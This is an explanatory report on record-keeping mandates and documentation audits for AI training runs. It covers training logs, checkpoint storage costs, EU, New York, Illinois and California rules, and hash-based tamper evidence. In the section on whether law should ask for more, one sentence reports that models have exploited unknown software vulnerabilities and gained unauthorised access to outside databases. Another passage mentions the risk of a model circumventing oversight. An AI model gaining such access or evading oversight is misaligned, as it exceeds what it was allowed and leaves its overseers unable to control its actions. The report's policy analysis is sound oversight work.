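# Record-keeping mandates and documentation audits for AI training runs

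## What a training run is and what records it leaves

Record-keeping mandates for AI training runs require a developer to document how it made a model and to make the documents available to outsiders entitled to see them. The documents cover the computation and data the developer used, the intermediate versions it saved and the tests it ran. Nobody can reconstruct this history from the finished model, a file of billions of numbers, so an authority depends at first on the developer's records. For instance, providers must notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists the verification of such reports among the points that may need further clarification. Drug manufacturers have had comparable duties for decades. They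 keep a record of every batch, and inspectors check for false records.

In a training run, software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from a starting state to a saved result. A run that stops and later resumes still counts as one run. At each step the software gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss) and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large run repeats this step about a million times on thousands of AI chips (GPUs) over weeks or months.

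### From the plan to the release

Two public projects described their work in enough detail to follow from beginning to end. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports how Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents stage by stage how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters.

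A developer has records of a training run before it starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company already knows at that point: the expected dates, the expected amount of computation, the datasets, the location and owner of the cluster, and which teams will test the model and for how long. Purchase orders for chips and contracts with cloud providers also date from before the run. These documents exist because suppliers want payment, and the suppliers keep copies.

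Developers next run small experiments. The Apertus team tested each design change separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, compared the loss with a baseline, and then combined the changes it wanted in a model twice the size. Each trial left code, settings and a loss curve for a model that nobody meant to release. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that this research phase can in some cases cost ten times as much as training the final model. Records of the final run alone may therefore cover only a small part of what the developer did.

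Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of general text, takes most of the chip-hours. Pre-training Apertus took about 1.1 million steps over 15 trillion tokens, on 2,048 chips and later 4,096. The supercomputer limited each job to 48 hours, so each job queued the next one, and the run of several months appears in the scheduler's log as dozens of consecutive jobs.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, and the work becomes less orderly. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the team first trained the model on example answers, testing four learning rates (which set the size of each parameter change) in parallel for 36 hours. It then evaluated and merged the results for about 12 more hours before choosing a checkpoint. Next, the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then ran about five days of reinforcement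 learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. Because the model generates part of its training text during reinforcement learning, a data manifest written before the run cannot list that text.

Developers also test the model during this process, which produces evaluation logs. Ettinger and colleagues state that they did not test Olmo 3 on a reserved set of benchmarks before release. Only a complete log of tests could support a claim that a test did not happen.

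### Which records make themselves

| Record | How it arises | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders, cloud contracts | Automatically, through accounting | How to tie chips to a particular run |
| Cluster job logs | Automatically, from the scheduler | How long to keep them |
| Code history | Automatically, once engineers use version control | Whether to save every change before running it |
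| Settings | Automatically, since the software reads them from a file | Whether to note changes in mid-run |
| Data manifest | On purpose | Whether to write one, and in what detail |
| Loss curve | Automatically | How finely to sample, and whether to keep abandoned stretches |
| Checkpoints | Automatically, at a set interval | How many to keep |
| Evaluation logs | Partly automatically, from the test software | Whether to keep full answers and unwelcome results |
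| Logbook of problems and decisions | On purpose | Whether to write one at all |

Even the automatic records depend on how the developer set up its work. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes training on rented cloud machines. The team received a new, anonymised selection of machines at every restart, so it could not keep a history of which ones had caused problems. A settings file records the plan for a run, which may differ from what happened. The Olmo 3 team scheduled the learning rate of its 32-billion-parameter model to end at 6.0 × 10^-5 after 5.93 trillion tokens, but stopped pre-training at 5.5 trillion, when the rate was 6.21 × 10^-5. The difference is tiny and the team reported it, but someone who had only the original schedule would get both the final rate and the amount of data wrong.

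The logbook is the record most likely to be missing, and the best-known example is old. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips at the end of 2021 and published its engineers' daily notes the following May. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a run that needed constant intervention. When the loss rose sharply, engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also switched to a simpler optimiser, the procedure that decides how much to change each parameter, then switched back, and they moved to a newer version of the training software during the run. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Zhang and colleagues had no count of automatic restarts but estimated more than 70, from the difference between the number of manual restarts and the number of machines they had taken out of service.

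Because the OPT records were published, outsiders could count the interruptions themselves. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites the records for more than 40 within two weeks. But engineers wrote such notes because they had to intervene, and they now intervene less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's later and much larger run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which only three needed significant manual work and software handled the rest. Engineers still deal with harder problems such as silent data corruption, where a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without raising an alarm. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes those cases as hard to debug and often in need of manual investigation. An inspector of a modern run should therefore expect extensive machine logs with little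 written explanation.

### A nearly complete record

The Apertus and Olmo 3 releases come close to a full training transcript, meaning the code, settings, ordered data and checkpoints needed to repeat the run. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the exact data mixes, every intermediate checkpoint, the training code and the logs. The Apertus team published its code, intermediate checkpoints, loss logs and the scripts that rebuild its data. Because the original data and loading code for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, were available, the Apertus team could also compare its design with that model on the same text. It ran the OLMo 2 data-loading software, saved the resulting tokens, and trained its own design on them for the first 20,000 steps.

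The Apertus report is also inconsistent about rollbacks. The caption under its loss curves describes all of pre-training as free of major loss spikes and rollbacks, but the nearby text mentions two rollbacks. One followed a single invalid loss value, which the team blamed on a hardware failure. The other ended an experiment with a faster, less precise number format. The loss rose sharply after roughly 300 billion tokens, so the team went back and continued in the old format. The team didn't hide either event, since the same report discloses both, but a curve that joins only the successful stretches omits computation that a full log of the chips' activity would include.

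The chip-hours figure needs similar care. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report about 6 million for the main run but say this is too low because it excludes weight loading, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They estimate that repeating the run would take around 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads, or 8.8 million chip-hours. A developer could honestly enter either number on a form under "chip-hours used".

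### What it costs to keep the checkpoints

Checkpoints are by far the bulkiest record, because each holds several times more than the model itself. Most of the arithmetic in training uses 16-bit numbers, at 2 bytes per parameter. The optimiser works on a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters (4 bytes) and keeps two running averages drawn from past corrections (8 bytes). *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter in the chips' memory, but 2 of those hold the current step's corrections, which a checkpoint can omit. That leaves 14. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same figure in another form, at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3:

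14 bytes × 405 billion = 5.67 trillion bytes, or about 5.7 terabytes per checkpoint

5.7 terabytes × 1,000 checkpoints = 5.7 petabytes

Two other sources imply similar figures. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a checkpoint of 1,863 gibibytes for a model of 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the software saves only the 32-bit copy and the two averages. At the same rate, a checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model would take 4.9 terabytes. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* reports that Meta's system writes a checkpoint of that model in 2.5 seconds at 2 terabytes per second, which implies a size of about 5 terabytes.

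Whether storing 5.7 petabytes is a burden depends on who is paying for it. The supercomputer that trained Apertus has 100 petabytes of disk storage, so a thousand such checkpoints would fill about 6 per cent of it. The Apertus training runs saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about 4,400 times for the 70-billion-parameter model. At 14 bytes per parameter, the full series would take 4.3 petabytes, and somewhat more in practice because the optimiser stores an additional average. The training text would take only 60 terabytes, at 4 bytes for each of its 15 trillion tokens.

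Developers save checkpoints to avoid repeating lost work after a failure, rather than for inspectors. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that the largest Llama 3 run met a failure every 2.8 hours. Once the next save has succeeded, developers have little need for the previous one. A rule requiring them to keep checkpoints must therefore specify how many to keep and what each must contain. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports 360 saved checkpoints for a 65-billion-parameter model, which at 14 bytes per parameter take up about 330 terabytes. Keeping only the 16-bit parameters cuts the storage to a seventh, but *LLMTailor* warns that training resumed without the optimiser's state can show large spikes or noisy updates, so such files are a poor basis for repeating a stretch of the run.

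### Where one run ends and the next begins

A mandate to keep the record of "the training run" does not fit a model produced by several runs. Olmo 3 Think 32B came from at least a dozen, by the definition above. Between pre-training and post-training, the team ran two training jobs in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting models. After the release, when a regulator might have considered the model's documentation complete, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. This added some 113,000 chip-hours, about 12 per cent of what the initial pre-training phase had taken. The Apertus team planned to train on 9 trillion tokens but extended training to 15 trillion while it was under way, using a learning-rate schedule that needs no fixed end. Erben and colleagues see the same difficulty at commercial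 developers, whose frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

Many models also start from another developer's model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces several such lineages and identifies every checkpoint by a hash, a short fingerprint of its files. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Zephyr starts from a model from the French company Mistral. The later model's developer can fully document its own stage and still know little about the earlier one. Synthetic data creates a similar but weaker dependence, since part of the training text is another model's output.

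AI agents make it harder to establish who did what. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its own models produced the ratings behind the second. If they are roughly right, a code history that attributes each change to an employee's account is weaker evidence than it used to be of who wrote the change or why. Agents can also start experiments faster than anyone will write them up. But agents work through written instructions and tool calls, which software can log as they happen. If the developer keeps those logs and the agents cannot edit them, they might preserve the reasons for a decision better than an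 engineer's memory does.

### Keeping, publishing and auditing

Keeping records, publishing them and having them audited are separate acts. Belfield argues that keeping records adds little burden, because companies already hold the information. Companies do object to publishing it. Start dates and the amount of computation used can alert competitors to a release, and critics of the companies allege that a detailed list of datasets may supply evidence for copyright suits. Belfield therefore suggests giving some details only to governments. An open release gives everyone the means to check the records, but nobody has to do it. A documentation audit requires someone to compare the records with each other and with outside evidence.

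One question is whether the record is authentic, meaning that it is what its author wrote at the time. The OPT run ended on 6 January 2022, and Meta published the logbook on 3 May. No one has suggested that Meta altered the notes before publication, but a reader could not tell from the published pages alone. If Meta had given an outside party a cryptographic hash of each entry during the run, readers could have checked that the entries were unchanged.

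An authentic record can still be inaccurate. The Falcon team found that many web-based monitoring tools plot only a sample of the measurements, even with smoothing switched off, and so can miss a sudden spike in the loss. When that happens, the saved chart shows exactly what the engineers saw that day but misrepresents the run.

Completeness is the hardest to establish because the auditor is looking for what is missing. The web page *OPT-175B* compares the start and end dates of Meta's run, which are 63 calendar days apart, with a lead engineer's statement that training took 56 days, leaving a week unaccounted for. The 114-page logbook may explain the gap, but the page's author had not searched it for an explanation.

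## What the law requires developers to keep, and who may ask for it

An auditor can find gaps in a training log only if the developer kept one, and few laws require that. The European Union and three US states impose duties on developers of the largest AI models, but most of these duties concern policies, summaries and descriptions rather than the underlying logs and files. Most also begin when a company releases a model, so an inspector may be able to demand little from a company that trains a model and uses it only internally.

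The EU has broad power to demand documents from developers but mostly lets them decide which underlying records to keep. The US states require developers to keep some records for set periods but give officials few express rights to see them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires the provider, the company that puts such a model on the market, to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin of the data and how the provider filtered it. It must also give the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic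 risk". The provider of such a model must also describe its evaluations, their results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

All of these are descriptions that a provider can write after the run is over. It could state that training took 3 × 10^25 operations without keeping the job logs it used to calculate the figure. The Model Documentation Form goes slightly further by including how the provider measured or estimated the computation. The form is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act.

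Signatories agree to keep each version of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to protect the information from unintended alterations. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a rule on authenticity, but the Code does not require signatories to give a hash to an outside party, so a deliberate change might leave no trace. The Code's safety chapter has a separate ten-year rule for descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and a five-year rule for documents about serious incidents.

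In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Article 54 of the Act partly covers companies outside the EU whether or not they signed, because it requires their representative in the EU to keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for 10 years.

The documentation duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it may demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model. It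 may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

An official who doubted a compute figure could ask for the job logs. A provider that had already routinely deleted them would still have to justify the figure, but would not have broken any explicit rule on keeping logs. The public sees much less than the AI Office, mainly a summary of the training data.

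The duty to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can begin before release. Under Article 52, the provider has two weeks from the day the model reaches the threshold, or from the day the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, but need not include a plan of the run or a list of its datasets.

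### New York's clause on replicable tests

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, came closest to a real record-keeping mandate. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to record the specific tests it had used to assess it, and their results, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It had to do so "as and when reasonably possible", which favours notes taken during testing over a later reconstruction. The developer had to keep this record, and an unredacted copy of its safety protocol with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

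This clause covered tests but did not mention training compute, datasets or checkpoints. The act let the state request the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, but gave it no similar right to the test records. An investigator would have needed a lawsuit, or the general powers of the attorney general, to obtain them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she had opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a dedicated state office and a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail". They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have based coverage on the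 cost of computation rather than on revenue. The deal also removed the test records, which City & State did not list among the losses.

Hochul signed the replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S8828, on 27 March 2026. It repealed the whole article and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original took effect on 19 March, 90 days after the governor signed it. If so, the test-record clause was in force for eight days.

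The new article no longer includes a general duty to keep test records. Its only retention rule requires a frontier developer that redacts a document it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. The published documents contain summaries of risk assessments and their results. Suppose a developer runs 400 tests of whether a model helps users make biological weapons, and reports the outcome in two sentences. If it blacks out one sentence, it must keep that sentence for five years, but the rule does not require it to keep records of the 400 tests. The rule also does not cover details the developer never put in the report, because leaving them out is not redaction.

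The new article also weakened the law on incomplete documents. The 2025 act prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents it required. S8828 drops the word "omissions" and prohibits materially false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor could still argue that a selective summary is misleading, but would have to base the argument on something the developer wrote.

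The penalties changed in a similar way. Under the 2025 act, a developer could be fined for any breach of the transparency section, which included the retention rules. S8828 instead lists the failures that lead to a fine: not publishing or transmitting a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own safety framework. Failure to retain unredacted information is not on the list, and the list applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

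A requirement to keep test records could still return in two ways. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to keep test logs would bind it. The state office may also write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no such broad rulemaking power. A rule that required developers to report test results in a fixed format would in practice make them keep the results, at least until they filed the report.

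New York has since begun to set up its supervision of developers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio report from September 2026, describes the first full-time appointment to DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. These bodies will be able to read frameworks, summaries and incident reports, but the act gives them no express power to demand the underlying records.

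### Illinois and California

Illinois has kept more of the idea that an outsider should check a developer's claims. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal.

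The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The act sets no period for keeping the evidence behind it. If the auditor cannot take copies and the developer later deletes the evidence, an inspector in 2031 might find a signed conclusion that nobody can check. The annual audit should discourage early deletion, because the auditor has to describe the information it reviewed, and a developer that wants a favourable report has a reason to keep its test records until the audit.

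State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both may also request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another section of the act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some of these documents, but the act creates no procedure for doing so.

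Both laws are modelled on California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The five-year rule for redacted information also comes from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53's retention rule is a weak basis for that verification because it covers only the redacted parts of published documents.

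A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers who offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law sets no retention period and does not require a data manifest with file hashes. In the 2025–26 session, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to verify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill listed training records that a developer must keep.

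### Two earlier attempts that began with training

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for reporting much earlier in a model's life. It instructed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of adversarial tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each one, which officials could have compared with the developers' claims. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

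California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a written safety protocol before training began. It also contained a clause on replicable test records that New York later adopted in nearly the same words. That clause would have applied before a developer used the model, even internally, for anything beyond training and evaluation. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model and keep records of those checks for seven years, so a company other than the developer would have held some evidence about the training run.

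| Regime | What the developer records | When the duty begins | How long it keeps the record | Who may see it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Descriptions of design, data, compute and energy; evaluations for the largest models | Release; notification of compute can come earlier | 10 years from release, under the Code | AI Office, on request; the public sees a data summary | Job logs, checkpoints, most internal-only models |
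| California SB 53 | Safety framework, release report, summaries of internal-use risk | Framework and summaries before release; report at release | 5 years, for redacted information only | Public; emergency services office receives the summaries | Test records, compute, data |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | Release to the public | No period | Public | File lists, hashes, internal-only models |
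| New York, 2025 text (repealed) | Safety protocol and its revisions; replicable test records | Before deployment, including the developer's own use | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials, for the protocol | Compute, data, express access to test records |
| New York, 2026 text (from January 2027) | As SB 53, plus a registration statement | Registration before development; report at release | 5 years, for redacted information only | Public; DIGIT receives the summaries | Test records, compute, data |
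| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53, plus registration and an annual audit report | Registration in 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Audit report: deployment plus 5 years; redacted information: 5 years | Auditor sees unredacted material; the state sees a redacted report | The auditor's evidence, compute, data |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training plans, security of parameters, adversarial test results | Planning or training | No period | Federal government | Datasets, retention |
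| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol; replicable test records | Protocol before training; tests before use or release | Availability plus 5 years | Attorney general, for the protocol | Datasets, checkpoints |

The retention periods differ more than they appear to. Take a model that a company releases in January 2027 and withdraws at the end of 2033. Under the European Code the documentation must survive until January 2037. New York's 2025 text would have protected the test records until the end of 2038. Under the 2026 text the developer could delete the redacted parts of its release report in January 2032, while the model was still in use. (This assumes that the five years run from publication, which the text does not specify.)

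None of the laws in force expressly requires a developer to keep a checkpoint, a loss curve or an engineer's logbook.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company with revenue above $500 million might finish training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2027, then use it only to write its own software.

In New York the company must register before it develops the model. The registration statement gives its names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. Its safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The company must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. California and Illinois impose broadly similar duties, though Illinois does not require the framework until 2028. DIGIT would know that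 the company existed, what its policy was and what it had concluded about the danger, but not necessarily how large the model was, what data went into it or which tests supported the conclusion.

All three states define a frontier model by the number of operations used to train it, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but surprisingly, none requires the developer to record that number. National Law Review sensibly advises companies to write a memorandum stating their computing assumptions, but a company close to the threshold could still decide that it was below it and leave no calculation for anyone to review.

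The quarterly summaries depend on what the company chooses to assess. The company must follow a framework that provides for assessments, so it cannot skip them entirely, but it writes that framework itself. Developers may also ask for a different schedule, and Davis Wright Tremaine suggests they consider negotiating one with fewer summaries. DIGIT must agree to any change, and National Law Review reports that DIGIT's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

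New York's 2025 text would have treated this company differently because it defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of a frontier model, except for training, developing or evaluating that model, evaluating other frontier models, or complying with the law. Using the model to write the company's software would have counted. Using it to help build a different model would apparently have counted too, since the exception for development covered only the model itself. The replicable-test clause would have applied from the first day of such use. S8828 and the Illinois law limit "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, and both exclude third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The difference matters more as developers such as Anthropic come to rely on their own models to write code.

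Under the Illinois retention rule, how long a developer must keep an audit report depends on how long "a frontier model" remains deployed. A company that has never released one would still need an annual audit from 2028, but it is unclear when the rule's five-year period would begin.

The phrase "placing on the market" has a similar effect in European law. According to the AI Act's preamble, the rules do not cover a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an internal model to build the product it sells in Europe might have trouble showing that the model was not essential. Until the AI Office or a court decides such a case, the company can probably act on its own interpretation of the rules.

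### Whether the law should ask for more

In her memorandum on the original New York bill, Hochul objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote her as promising published frameworks with "standardized criteria" instead. Her objection is fair when applied to the clause on test records. A test's result can depend on the exact version of the model, its available tools, the wording of the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring software. The act did not say which of these a developer had to save, and a company that guessed wrong risked a fine of up to $10 million.

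The governor's complaint about vague wording does not explain why the duty itself had to be removed. The legislature could have listed the items, or kept the clause and let the new office define it, since S8828 gave that office the power to make rules.

Trade secrets and security are better arguments against publishing records than against keeping them. A complete file of tests on biological weapons would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it, and the settings of a successful run would be valuable to a competitor. New York's original clause required developers to retain the test records, not to publish them. Retention does carry some risk, because stored records can be stolen, but developers already guard model parameters that are worth far more to a thief.

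The cost argument is stronger for some records than for others. Keeping every full checkpoint of a very large model would be expensive, but test logs are mostly text and are tiny by comparison. The larger expense for test logs is staff time, but signatories to the European Code must already write detailed descriptions of their evaluations and keep them for 10 years. A US rule on test records would mostly require these companies to keep the raw material as well.

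A more general reason for restraint is that nobody yet knows which records will matter. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed to serious risks. A list of required records written in 2022 might have focused on pre-training and missed most of what developers now do with reinforcement learning. US companies also have to preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, so some records will survive without a special statute.

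But uncertainty is also a reason to keep more records. A legislature can require more publication later, but it cannot recover test logs that a developer has deleted. A duty to preserve evidence for litigation comes too late if nobody suspected a problem while the logs existed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy. Ziosi reports that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and officials who investigate such an incident will want to know what the developer's tests had found months earlier. For test records, settings files and job logs, which are small and mostly exist already, the case for a fixed retention period seems stronger than the case against. The case is much less clear for full sets of checkpoints.

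The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that his later policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. Illinois has prepared for a federal replacement by allowing developers to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws without such a replacement, the main fixed retention periods for American developers' model documentation would be those in European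 law.

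## How records can be fixed in time so that later changes show

A retention period sets how long a developer must keep a file, but an inspector who receives the file years later also needs to know whether anyone has edited it. A developer could make any later edit detectable, at almost no cost, by hashing each record on the day it creates the record and giving the hash to an outside party to keep. The inspector can then hash the file again and check that the two hashes match.

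### One hash for a day's files

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 32 bytes. It reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value. The value after the last block is the hash. Each block affects all later mixing, so changing one digit in a log of several gigabytes produces a hash that looks nothing like the old one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash as a given one.

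Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, so an outsider who has only the hash normally learns nothing about the contents. The exception is a record with very few possible contents, such as a test result that reads either "pass" or "fail", because the outsider could hash both words and see which one matches. A developer can prevent this by adding random bytes to the record before hashing it and keeping those bytes with the file.

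A hash kept only in the developer's own files protects mainly against accidental changes, since anyone who edits a file can also replace its hash. The hash commits the developer to the original record only when someone else holds a copy of the hash.

A large training run produces thousands of files, and a structure called a Merkle tree reduces them to a single hash. Suppose a developer has 1,000 files from one day, including job logs, settings, loss curves and test results. Its software hashes each file, then joins the 1,000 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. The developer lodges only the root. At 1,000 files a day, a 90-day run would produce 90,000 files, covered by 90 roots totalling 2,880 bytes.

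Two years later an inspector asks for one job log from that day. The developer hands over the log and about ten hashes, starting with the one paired with the log's hash, then the one paired with the hash of those two, and so on up the tree. The inspector hashes the log, joins the result to the first of these hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats the step with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root from 14 March, the log has not changed.

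The ten hashes take up 320 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 999 files. This matters for the argument over trade secrets, because a state office could receive a root every day without being able to read any of the records. New York's DIGIT could plausibly write a rule requiring this.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to checkpoints. In its design, a scientist hashes the checkpoints from each pass through the training data into one tree and posts the root on a shared ledger. A random draw then selects the segments of the run that a verifier will check, and the scientist may delete the rest. This used 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint. The saving would help with a model whose checkpoints take up 5.7 terabytes each, but the team tested models of at most about 500,000 parameters and did not implement the ledger. Each draw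 must also reveal nothing about which later segments the verifier will check.

### Dating the hash

An outsider who holds the root must also be able to show when it arrived. A timestamping service does this by attaching the date and time to the root and signing the result with a private key, a number known only to the service. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The inspector must trust that the service set its clock correctly and kept its key secret, though a developer can reduce this reliance on one service by using two unrelated ones.

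A public append-only log reduces the need to trust its operator. The operator adds each new entry at the end and regularly publishes a hash computed over the whole list. Anyone who saved an earlier hash can ask for proof that the current list still begins with the same entries. The operator could not supply that proof if it had removed or backdated any of those entries. The protection depends on outsiders saving the published hashes and comparing them with one another.

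Both methods establish the latest date on which a file could have been written. A file covered by Tuesday's root existed by Tuesday, but it may be a year older. If the earliest date also matters, the developer can begin the file with a value nobody could have known beforehand, such as that morning's published hash from a public log.

A commitment proves that a record's exact content existed by a given date and has not changed since, but not that the content is true. If an engineer enters 3 × 10^25 operations when the correct figure is 5 × 10^25, the record will still match its commitment.

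Lodging a root does not prove that the developer left nothing out, although good practice can make omissions easier to detect. A developer can do this every day, even when little has happened, so that a missing day is obvious. It can also include an index of all the day's files, so that an inspector notices if the developer cannot produce one of them, but a file that was never indexed leaves no trace. Checkpoints allow a stricter test, because each segment of a run should start where the previous one ended, and the last should end at the released model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this test requires only the committed hashes. It would expose a gap in the middle of a run but not a separate run that the developer never mentioned.

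A hash also cannot restore a lost file. Under New York's 2026 text, a developer could deposit a root hash every day and later delete the test logs used to compute it without breaking the retention rule.

### What stockbrokers have to do

American law already has detailed rules for keeping electronic records unaltered in the securities industry. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, these firms must keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three.

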